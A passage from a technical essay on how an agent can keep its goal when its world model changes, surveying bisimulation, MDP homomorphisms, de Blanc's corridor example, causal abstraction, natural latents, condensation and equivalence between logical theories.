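Bisimulation allows a new model to add distinctions that make no difference to how the states respond to actions. In the room example, the old model has the states cold, right and hot, and the new model also records whether the air is dry or damp. If the goal concerns only temperature, and an hour of heating always raises it by one step, then "cold", "cold and dry" and "cold and damp" belong in one class. The models are bisimilar although one has three states and the other six. Definitional equivalence would reject this refinement. But if damp air takes two hours to heat up, the models are no longer bisimilar, because after one hour "cold and dry" has become "right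 and dry" while "cold and damp" is still cold, so "cold and damp" no longer matches the old "cold".

The classes are also easy to compute for a small model. The procedure in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) starts from any rough sorting of the states, such as one by reward. It splits a class whenever its members differ in their probability of moving into some class, and stops when no class needs splitting. This produces the fewest classes that keep apart the states sorted apart at the start and still allow changes of class to be predicted from the current class.

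Bisimulation can be stricter than matched predictions. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro and Panangaden compare it with trace equivalence, which requires only that every sequence of actions give the same probabilities for every sequence of observations. They find that how the two relate depends on how much of the state the agent can observe. For example, one machine tosses a coin when the agent pays and keeps it covered until the agent presses a button, while another tosses the coin only when the agent presses the button. The agent sees heads half the time with either machine. But after payment, the first machine has two possible hidden states, each with a certain outcome, and the second has one state with an uncertain outcome, so no bisimulation matches them. The goal of having the covered coin be heads makes sense only for the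 first machine.

### Homomorphisms

To move a goal, the agent needs a map from new states to old ones. Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, define a map that also translates actions. Write P₁ and R₁ for the transitions and rewards of the new model, and P₀ and R₀ for those of the old one. A homomorphism consists of a map φ from new states to old ones and, for each new state s, a map g_s from the actions available in s to those available in φ(s). The maps must cover all the old states and actions, and satisfy two equations:

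R₀(φ(s), g_s(a)) = R₁(s, a)

P₀(o | φ(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P₁(s′ | s, a), summed over all new states s′ with φ(s′) = o

The first equation requires an action to earn the same reward before and after translation. The second requires the old model's probability of reaching o to equal the new model's probability of reaching any of the states that φ translates as o.

The translation of an action can depend on the state. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a square grid with a goal in one corner. The grid looks the same when reflected in the diagonal through that corner. Moving east from one cell and moving north from its mirror image both end one step closer to the goal, in cells that are also mirror images, so a homomorphism can merge the two starting cells. If every action had to keep its name, no two cells of this grid could merge.

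Ravindran and Barto show that an agent can solve the simpler model and use the solution in the detailed one. In a state s of the detailed model, the agent finds φ(s), looks up the best action there, and takes any action that g_s maps to it. The resulting policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) is optimal in the detailed model. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) notes that later work extended the result to the value of every policy carried over this way, including bad ones.

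This follows by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every state is worth 0 in both models. If s and φ(s) are worth the same with n steps left, they are also worth the same with n + 1, because the first equation makes the next reward the same and the second makes the agent equally likely in both models to reach states of any given value. An agent whose new model is a refinement of this kind can therefore keep using its old plans.

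### Approximate matches

Exact bisimulation is fragile. Agents usually estimate their probabilities from data, and a change in the sixth decimal place can break a match. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. In a common form, it is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ·W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. W is the cheapest way to turn one distribution of next states into the other, if moving a unit of probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v). The definition refers to itself, but we can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

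The distance puts a limit on how much the values of two states can differ:

|V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

where V\* is the value of a state to an agent that acts optimally. For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose that v yields 1 point per step forever and u yields nothing. Their distance is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If s leads to v with probability 0.50 and t does so with probability 0.52, and both otherwise lead to u, the distance between s and t is 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18. Their values are 4.5 and 4.68, so here the limit is exact.

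Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same limit for states of two different models. They also limit what an agent loses if it keeps an old policy and uses φ to look up its actions. If the policy was optimal in the old model, then in every new state the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × the largest distance between a new state and its translation.

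With γ at 0.9 and a largest distance of 0.18, the loss is at most 3.6 points. This guarantee is weak because the highest possible value is 10, although the actual loss may be much smaller. In tests on random models with 20 states and 5 actions, Tao and colleagues found that their limit held consistently, while an earlier measure of similarity failed to limit the loss.

The guarantee becomes useless as γ approaches 1, because 2/(1 − γ) grows without limit. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) constructs distances for agents that don't discount the future. These distances limit differences in total reward when the total is finite, and for agents that care about long-run average reward, they limit the head start that one state gives over another. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend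 their results to models with different actions, which would help an agent that has new motors.

### The missing reward

All these results assume that we know the rewards in both models. An agent that has just changed its world model knows R₀ but still has to find R₁. The agent could define R₁ by the first of Ravindran and Barto's equations, which amounts to pulling back its goal. But then the equation holds for any φ, so it can't help the agent choose one.

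Guessing R₁ is risky because the rewards help determine which states match. In an example from Ferns and colleagues, a model has four states and one action. If no state gives a reward, all four are bisimilar. If one state gives even a tiny reward, that state no longer matches the others, and two of the others match only if they lead to it with exactly the same probability.

Without rewards, the agent has only the transition equation, and a φ that reverses the goal can satisfy it. For example, suppose the agent can move left or right along a row of cells. If φ sends each cell to its mirror image and g swaps "left" and "right", the transition equation holds perfectly, but the goal of standing at the right end becomes the goal of standing at the left end. By the theorem, the agent's plans for the left end will be optimal.

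Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, offer a partial way out. They replace the reward with an output function y, which picks out some feature of the situation, such as a robot's location. The first equation becomes

y₀(φ(s), g_s(a)) = y₁(s, a).

Any reward that depends only on the output then carries over, so a single φ works for every goal about the robot's location. If the row of cells has an output that differs between its two ends, the mirror image no longer qualifies.

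Wolfe and Barto wanted to reuse one simplified model for many tasks, and their method does this well. When the world model changes, though, someone still has to identify the output y in the new model. This is easy if y is a sensor reading, but if y is the number of diamonds in the room, it is as hard as finding diamonds among protons.

Sensor readings can still support goals about hidden states, because the agent can tell those states apart by how they respond to its actions. Two cells in the middle of a corridor may look identical, but if one step left reveals the end wall only from the first cell, no bisimulation will match them.

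### Four cells become five

De Blanc uses sensors and actions in this way to find φ without knowing any rewards in the new model. The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. In these models, each action leads from one state to the next with some probability, and each state produces a sensor reading with some probability. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

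De Blanc sets three conditions on φ:

1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, so the labels on their states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, φ is an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

The third condition matters most in practice. De Blanc argues that two models of the same reality should resemble each other because both should resemble that reality.

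To meet these conditions, the method looks for φ together with a second map that runs from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes the second map as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. We can write both maps as matrices in which each column is a probability distribution. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices that give the next state after action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices that give the sensor reading in each state. The method minimises

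Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description, because the printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over columns. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero if p and q are the same, and grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p.

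The first term tests whether the old model can replace the new one. The agent translates a state of the new model into a state of the old one, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The second term tests whether translated states give the right sensor readings. The other two terms repeat these tests in the opposite direction.

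De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

The two corridors are not bisimilar. Three steps right from the left end reach the right end of the old corridor but not of the new one. No cell of one corridor can match any cell of the other. If two cells matched, four steps left would take the agent to the left end from both of them, so the left ends would also have to match. An exact test therefore gives the agent no matching cells to use in carrying over its goal, even though the corridors are obviously similar.

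De Blanc's program starts from random maps and makes small changes that lower the total. This procedure can get stuck, and de Blanc reports several different stopping points. The best of ten runs gave this φ, where each column shows how a new cell translates into old ones:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old cell 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
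| **Old cell 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old cell 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old cell 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells correspond to the old end cells, and the new middle cell is about equally likely to be old cell 2 or old cell 3. The old goal gives the four cells utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by φ selects its bottom row, so the pulled-back goal is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should be.

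This is a good result, but an easy one, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The sensor terms alone favour a φ that maps the right end, and only the right end, to the right end, so the goal would have carried over even if φ had scrambled the cells in between.

A goal about a cell that the sensors can't identify is a harder test. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). The pulled-back goal is then the second row of the table, (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent gets full credit in new cell 2 and about half credit in the middle cell, even though its old goal gave no partial credit.

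Whether the half credit is reasonable depends on why the designers chose old cell 2. That cell was one step from the left end, like cell 2 in the new corridor, and two steps from the right end, like the new middle cell. If the designers chose it because it is next to a door at the left end, the middle cell should get nothing. If they chose it because it is two steps from a hazard at the right end, the middle cell is the one they wanted. The method has no access to their reasons, so it relies only on the similarity of the two corridors.

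If moving carries no penalty, the agent will go to new cell 2 and the half credit won't matter. But if each step carries a penalty of 0.6 points and the agent starts in the middle cell, it will stay there, because moving to cell 2 would gain only 0.497 points before the penalty. An agent that gave the middle cell no credit would move.

The match is also less exact in the middle than at the ends. An agent that moves right from the new middle cell is certain to reach new cell 4. Predicting the same move through the old model gives new cell 4 with probability 0.36, the right end with probability 0.50 and no movement with probability 0.14. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, which is true of the ends but not of the new middle cell. That cell comes back as itself with probability 0.28 and as each of its neighbours with probability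 about 0.36.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also leaves open how to match models whose time steps differ in length. Still, without labels or rewards, it finds a usable φ for two models that aren't exactly the same on any of the views so far.

### Intervening and translating

De Blanc's comparison covers only the actions the agent can take. Researchers who study causation apply a similar test to any change someone could make to a system. A causal model has variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that determines its value from the others. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for instance by fixing a heater at full power regardless of the thermostat's reading.

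Suppose φ translates the states of a detailed causal model into those of a simpler one, and ω translates interventions. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

φ(outcome of intervention i in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(i) in the simpler model.

For example, an agent's old model has one variable for heating power, H, and predicts a room temperature of 10 + 5H degrees. Its new model has two heaters, A and B, each either off (0) or on (1), and φ adds them to get H. If the temperature in the new model is 10 + 5A + 5B, the two routes always agree. But if heater B is by an open window, the temperature might be 10 + 5A + 2B. Switching on B alone then gives 12 degrees in the new model, while the old model predicts 15 because φ maps this to H = 1. The agent can no longer treat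 "one unit of heating" as a single action, because its effect depends on which heater is on.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) under the name "exact transformation". They require ω to preserve order, so that if one intervention includes another, its translation includes the other's translation. They don't say how to choose among the transformations that qualify. Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) by deriving ω from φ. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) says their examples show that exact transformation is arguably too flexible. In Beckers and Halpern's strictest version, each variable of the simpler model summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. Some restriction of this kind on φ is necessary, because the condition excludes very little if φ can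 be any map.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) generalize the condition to include interventions that modify a mechanism without replacing it. If φ is one-to-one, they regard the two models as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up. If φ merges states, the simpler model leaves out detail but is still accurate. Exact transformations can also be chained, so if an agent changes its model twice and each change meets the condition, the combined translation meets it too.

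An agent whose goal is to forecast tomorrow's temperature does not need its models to agree about interventions. Suppose one model has the room's temperature determine the thermometer reading, and another has the reading determine the temperature. As long as nobody interferes, they can both fit the same records and make the same forecasts. But if someone holds a match under the thermometer, only the second model predicts that the room will warm up. An agent that wants the room to be warm needs a model that correctly predicts the effect of the match.

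For a goal like that, the models have to agree about the actions the agent can take, which a homomorphism already requires. Goals about what *would* happen require agreement about more than those actions. Suppose a caretaker agent wants its building to have a smoke alarm that would sound if there were smoke. If the agent can't make smoke and its models never predict any, a working alarm and a broken one may respond alike to everything the agent does, so a bisimulation can put them in the same class. A causal abstraction has to distinguish them if filling the room with smoke is one of the interventions on which the models must agree.

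## Sixth view: only the quantities a goal mentions need to match

On the sixth view, two world models count as the same for a goal if the quantities the goal mentions have counterparts in both, however much the models differ elsewhere. Goals normally carry over in this way, on this view. For example, when de Blanc's corridor grew from four cells to five, the agent kept its goal because it could identify the right-hand end of the new corridor. It made no difference how the cells in between matched up.

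Suppose the old utility function depends on a single quantity q, such as the temperature of a lobby, so that U(o) = w(q(o)), where w gives each temperature a value. The agent then needs only a rule q′ that gives the lobby's temperature in each new state, rather than a complete map from new states to old ones. It can score a new state s as w(q′(s)).

This view is appealing because it requires so little. An agent that looks after a building may revise its models of the plumbing, the lifts and the tenants' habits. Any of these revisions can break an equivalence between the whole models, but none affects the goal of keeping the lobby at 20 degrees. The hard part is making sure that q′ is the same quantity as q, because an agent that may choose any rule for matching them could choose one that swaps hot and cold.

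### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a new model has to contain a quantity from an old one. They want to explain how different minds arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word could refer to before they heard it. This needs explaining because two models can make the same predictions with very different internal workings, which seems to leave no basis for translating between them.

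They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to every combination of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a hidden variable, or latent, to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, and the two latents may be quite different. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If Alice is an agent with its old model and Bob is the same agent with its new one, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's is the rule q′.

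The answer depends on two conditions on a latent Λ:

- *Mediation.* Once we know Λ, neither observable gives any further information about the other: P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ)·P(x₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Each observable alone is enough to work out Λ: there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact molecular states of two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature of the gas is redundant because we can estimate it very precisely from either portion. It also mediates because the molecules move so chaotically that learning X₁ gives us almost no information about X₂, or vice versa, once we know the temperature. Both conditions hold only approximately here, as they do in most interesting cases.

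Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. To see why in the exact case, suppose "warm or cold" is redundant, but given some value of Bob's mediator, warm and cold each have a 50% chance. X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value, so the answers we get from them would also be independent, and would disagree half the time. But redundancy requires the two answers always to agree. So every value of Bob's mediator must determine whether the gas is warm or cold.

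Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, and conclude that natural latents are exactly the ones with a guaranteed translation.

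Weaker conditions are enough for an agent that only wants to keep its goal, because the argument uses only the redundancy of the old quantity and the mediation of the new latent. For example, "above 20 degrees" does not mediate between the two portions of gas, because they share an exact temperature, not just whether it is above 20 degrees. But it is redundant, so a goal about it carries over to any new model whose latent mediates.

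The link through the observables also rules out a reversed translation. The agent can find q′ for a new state by working out which molecular states the new model predicts for one portion of the gas and applying its old rule f₁ to them. A q′ that swapped hot and cold would be wrong for both portions.

X₁ and X₂ can also be the same system at two times. In a sealed, insulated flask, the molecules' positions an hour from now will be almost unrelated to their positions now, but their total energy will be the same. The energy is therefore approximately a natural latent between the two states of the flask, and any model that explains how the later state depends on the earlier one has to determine it.

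### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case where redundancy is only approximate. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. The winner of the first batch is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it, and the second usually does too, since the same side tends to win both. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall from exact redundancy as the average uncertainty about the first winner that remains after seeing the second batch, which is 0.058 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Most of the shortfall comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the range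 of possible biases.

In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable, once we know the mediator, is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The factor of 2 allows for an error in each batch. Here the first batch has no error, so a more careful count gives a limit of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

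Suppose an agent's goal is for heads to win the first batch, but its new model contains only the coin's bias. It can translate every bias above one half as "heads won" and will be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

That figure is an average over the coins the agent expects to meet, but agents with goals influence which coins they meet. If the agent can choose its coin and picks an almost fair one because it is cheapest, the translation will be wrong nearly half the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its setting contains no actions. The gas example has the same weakness. Either portion reveals the temperature of the whole gas only while the gas is in equilibrium, so an agent that puts a heater in one corner destroys the redundancy its translation relied on.

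### Where the guarantee runs out

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain or no rain, and agree 75% of the time. All four combinations of reports occur, so any quantity we could always compute correctly from either report alone must be constant, and a constant can't explain why the stations tend to agree. Grouping observations sometimes helps. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about how it is loaded, but 500 rolls reveal a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the next 500 as the other.

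Even 500 rolls give only an estimate of the latent, while redundancy requires them to determine it almost exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured that this makes little difference, because if each batch gives nearly all the information about a latent that both batches give together, there should be another latent that each batch nearly determines. This second latent would be roughly a rounded version of the first. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours' work, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof followed a year after the first.

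Requiring both models to make the same predictions is a more serious limit for an agent that has just improved its model. Only the predictions for X₁ and X₂ need to match, but a near match is not always enough, even though the theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. A version based on the lengths of computer programs handles near matches better. Classical and quantum physics give nearly the same predictions for a gas at room temperature but different ones for a crystal near absolute zero. So the guarantee is most useful to de Blanc's temperature agent in ordinary conditions, where its two rules for temperature give the same answer anyway, and doesn't apply near absolute zero, where the agent has to choose between them. If an agent swaps an ordinary camera for an infrared one, its old and new models may have no observables in common.

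The two models must also divide the world in the same way. Suppose each floor of a two-storey building has its own thermostat. If X₁ is the east half of the building and X₂ the west half, each half includes part of both floors, so the upstairs temperature is redundant. If X₁ is the upper floor and X₂ the lower one, you can learn the upstairs temperature only from X₁, so the guarantee doesn't cover a goal about that temperature.

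For some goals, no way of dividing the building into parts helps. Suppose an agent wants a sealed envelope in a drawer to contain a cheque, and nothing outside the envelope shows whether it does. A new latent has to explain only what different parts of the building have in common, so it can leave the cheque out. The new model may still represent the cheque, but the agent can't count on it.

Wentworth and Lorell expect that the things people and machines have concepts for are fairly often natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two observables, so a system that can pass on only a little information has reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observable determines, which suits a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail. This is plausible for temperature and for diamond, since any two fragments of a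 diamond have the same crystal structure, but it helps less with the cheque.

The theorem also doesn't supply the translation, so the agent has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to establish which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world, and that this is hard. An agent has to do the same work inside its new model before it can apply f₁.

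### Using a translation without finding it

In some cases it is enough to know that a translation exists. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study how an AI system could use a person's ratings to learn what they want, when the person may misjudge what the system has done. They assume the person describes each history by the degree to which each feature on a list is present, and values the history by adding up these degrees, weighted by how much the person likes each feature. The AI system has its own, richer list of features.

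Suppose a person cares about warmth and noise, while the system keeps track of the hours for which it runs heater A, heater B and a fan. Each hour of either heater adds one unit of warmth. Heater B is loud, and the fan makes some noise too:

| | Heater A, per hour | Heater B, per hour | Fan, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warmth** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Noise** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

This table is a linear translation from the system's features to the person's. If the person gives 3 points for a unit of warmth and takes off 1 for a unit of noise, the matching rewards are 3 points for an hour of heater A, 3 − 2 = 1 for heater B and −1 for the fan. In the person's features, a day with two hours of A, one of B and one of the fan has 3 units of warmth and 3 of noise, worth 9 − 3 = 6 points. The system's rewards for the same day also total 6 + 1 − 1 = 6.

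Suppose the person rates that day from a silent video, believes there was no noise, and gives it 9 points. The system shouldn't conclude that the day was worth 9. It needs a description, in its own features, of what the person believed, such as three hours of heater A and nothing else. In the table, this corresponds to 3 units of warmth and no noise, which accounts for the rating.

Lang and Forré say that the system's features *cover* the person's if, whatever the person likes, some set of rewards on the system's features gives the same value to every history and the same rating to every observation. They prove that this holds exactly when a single linear map correctly translates both the actual features and the believed ones. This equivalence assumes that we rule out no rewards in advance. If we know something about the person's values, such a map is still sufficient but no longer necessary.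 As the sixth view holds, the system's features then have to represent only what the goal depends on. For instance, if we know that the person doesn't mind noise, the features don't have to represent noise.

In practice, nobody has to write down the table. The system can fit rewards for its heaters and fan directly to the person's ratings. It will value every history correctly if its features cover the person's and the ratings are informative enough. The ratings are informative enough if the features the person believes in vary enough between observations. If every video is silent, no rating depends on noise, and the system can't learn that noise is bad. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rates four blocks of code but misses a security hole in one of them, so the ratings are compatible with a preference for security holes. If the reviewer also rates a fifth block and notices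 a hole there, the ambiguity disappears, even though the reviewer is still wrong about the earlier block.

Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large trained network as the richer features. To represent the person's beliefs, they would need a second version of the network with the same blind spots as the person. They propose prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training, and describe this as the most speculative part of the plan. An agent that replaces its own world model has an easier task, because it can run its old model on sample situations, see exactly what it would have believed, and rate the results with its old utility function.

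However, the linear form limits which goals can be expressed. If the person wants the room "warm enough" and three hours of heating achieve that, a fourth hour adds nothing. No fixed number of points per hour can represent this, so the system would already need "warm enough" as one of its features. Lang and Forré also assume an exact translation and leave an approximate version to future work.

### Condensation

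No guarantee covers the envelope with the cheque, because a mediating latent may leave out information that only one part of the world reveals. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) requires a model to keep this information too, and addresses how the model should organise it.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk that keeps its knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Information that two questions both draw on should go in its own notebook, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice.

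*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then cat or dog in the first case, and hammer or saw in the second, with equal chances. If each notebook holds one whole word, it contains 2 bits, and the clerk fetches 4 bits to answer a question about the first two words. But those two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, the clerk fetches only 3 bits: 1 for the topic and 1 for each of the two words. A condensation is perfect if, for every possible set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as many bits as the answers contain.

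Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same data largely agree. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes the result in terms of bundles, each made up of a notebook and every notebook that has all of its tags and more. Each bundle determines the corresponding bundle in the other condensation, and vice versa. No other notebook has all of the topic notebook's tags, so the two topic notebooks match by themselves, but the notebooks for the first word may not. One agent might write 0 for cat or hammer, and the other might write 0 for cat or saw. Neither digit determines the other until we know the topic. An agent that wants the first word to be "cat" can therefore carry its goal over, but only if it translates the digit and the topic together.

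Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem, which also covers information that only some of the observables share. Because the notebooks have to reproduce every answer, the cheque must be recorded somewhere in the notebooks tagged with the drawer. But condensation requires more of the new model, because both agents must organise their information well, whereas Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any latent that mediates.

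Demski notes that some data has no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation, and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to get answers from the notebooks. Kirchner adds that the theory provides no method for finding a good set of notebooks. Kirchner computed scores for features taken from small language models but did not test whether two representations with good scores agree.

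Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker forms of agreement, using the example of a walker who steps left or right at random. One modeller records the walker's position halfway through the walk, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another divides the walk at different moments. The two sets of recorded positions don't match one to one, but a few positions from one set are enough to estimate any position in the other fairly confidently. If an agent's goal is about the walker's position at noon, and its new model records the position at 11:58 and 12:03, the agent would have to estimate the noon position from those two.

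## Where the criteria disagree, and what each verdict does to a goal

For theories in first-order logic, definitional equivalence implies Morita equivalence, which implies categorical equivalence. Barrett and Halvorson prove both implications and show that neither reverses. For example, the two models of the animal shelter are Morita equivalent but not definitionally equivalent.

Morita equivalence implies categorical equivalence because adding definitions to a theory leaves its category unchanged, up to equivalence. Each structure, and each map between structures, extends to the new vocabulary in essentially one way. So if two theories have a common extension of this kind, their categories are both equivalent to the extension's category, and therefore to each other.

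This holds only for the right choice of arrows. Barrett and Halvorson use elementary embeddings, which are maps that preserve the truth of every formula. An example in Hans Halvorson's chapter *Semantic Metalogic Redux* (2019) shows how a looser choice can make the ranking fail. One theory's only axiom is that there are exactly two things. The other adds a word for "different from", so the theories are definitionally equivalent. If arrows have to preserve only a theory's own vocabulary, an arrow can merge the two things in the first theory but not in the second, where it has to preserve the difference between them. The theories' categories of models are then not equivalent.

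An agent can rely on less under the weaker criteria. A definitional equivalence translates every formula, and a Morita equivalence translates every complete sentence. A categorical equivalence matches whole structures, but the new theory may have no sentence that is true in exactly the structures matched to those where the old goal is met.

Mutual interpretability, which requires only that each theory interpret the other, doesn't fit into this ranking. Meadows (2023) gives an example in *Beyond Linguistic Interpretation in Theory Comparison*. One theory says that exactly one thing exists. The other says that exactly two things exist, a and b, and that a relation holds only from a to b. The theories are Morita equivalent, because the disjoint union of the single thing with itself gives two things. But the first theory cannot interpret the second by ordinary definitions, which can leave objects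 out but can't add any.

### Counting things

An agent that values the number of things would score twice as high after moving from Meadows's first theory to the second. If a new model doubled every count, the agent would make the same choices, even between gambles, because all its expected utilities would double. Other changes to the counts can alter its choices.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a world that contains three things, for example three marbles. Some logicians hold that any things taken together make up a further thing, so they would count seven things: the three marbles, the three pairs and the trio. In general, they would count 2ⁿ − 1 things in a world with n basic things. Putnam thought three and seven were both correct counts, and that the number of things in the world depends on the language we choose.

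These two theories are Morita equivalent but not definitionally equivalent, because definitionally equivalent theories must agree on the number of things. We can construct the combinations from the marbles by taking all ordered triples of marbles, with repeats allowed, and putting two triples in the same class if they contain the same marbles. This sorts the 27 triples into seven classes, one for each combination. We recover the marbles by taking the combinations that have no smaller parts. If the world might contain up to five marbles, we can use lists of five instead of triples. The number of marbles must have some limit, because the four constructions cannot produce collections of every finite size.

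Suppose an agent values the number of things and must choose between a world with four marbles for certain and a gamble with an even chance of three or five.

| What the agent counts | Four marbles for certain | Even chance of three or five |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles | 4 | (3 + 5)/2 = 4 |
| All combinations | 15 | (7 + 31)/2 = 19 |

In its old model the agent counts marbles and is indifferent. If it adopts the model with combinations and translates "thing" as "thing with no smaller parts", it is still indifferent. If it keeps the word "thing", it prefers the gamble. It would even accept a 40% chance of five marbles and a 60% chance of three, because although the expected number of marbles is only 3.8, the expected number of combinations is 16.6, still more than 15.

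This mistake would be easy to miss in testing. More marbles always make more combinations, so the agent ranks all certain outcomes correctly and can go wrong only when choosing between gambles.

Meadows shows that definitional and Morita equivalence agree for some strong theories. Both theories being compared must be able to code finite sequences of their objects as single objects, and imitate products, unions and quotients without adding new kinds. Ordinary set theory can do this. But theories this strong have infinitely many objects, so a goal to maximise the total number of things would be useless in them anyway.

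### Points, lines and branches

Putnam and Nelson Goodman also used geometry to argue that there is no single fact about what exists. *Semantic Metalogic Redux* replies that geometry with points and geometry with lines are equivalent, so they don't threaten the idea of an objective world. The translation defines a line as a class of pairs of different points, with two pairs in the same class if they lie along the same line. In the other direction, it defines a point as a class of pairs of crossing lines.

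The chapter's example is a figure with six lines and five points. A square with both diagonals is a figure of this kind: extend its sides and diagonals, and the six lines meet only at the four corners and the centre. Compare it with four lines of which no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Those four lines have six crossings:

| Figure | Lines | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Square with both diagonals | 6 | 5 |
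| Four lines in general position | 4 | 6 |

An agent that wants as many things as possible prefers the four lines if its model contains only points, and the square if its model contains only lines. This reversal is worse than the problem with the marbles, because it affects a choice between outcomes that are certain. The translation prevents it. If the old model contained only points, the agent should count classes of crossing lines in the new one.

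*Semantic Metalogic Redux* cites Theodore Sider and Peter van Inwagen as realists who hold that at most one of the two geometries is correct at the fundamental level. We would never know which, if either, is correct, so an agent that wanted to count fundamental things could never find out how well it had done.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, raises a similar problem. On this interpretation, both results of a quantum coin toss occur, each in its own branch of the world. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability that standard quantum mechanics gives to its result.

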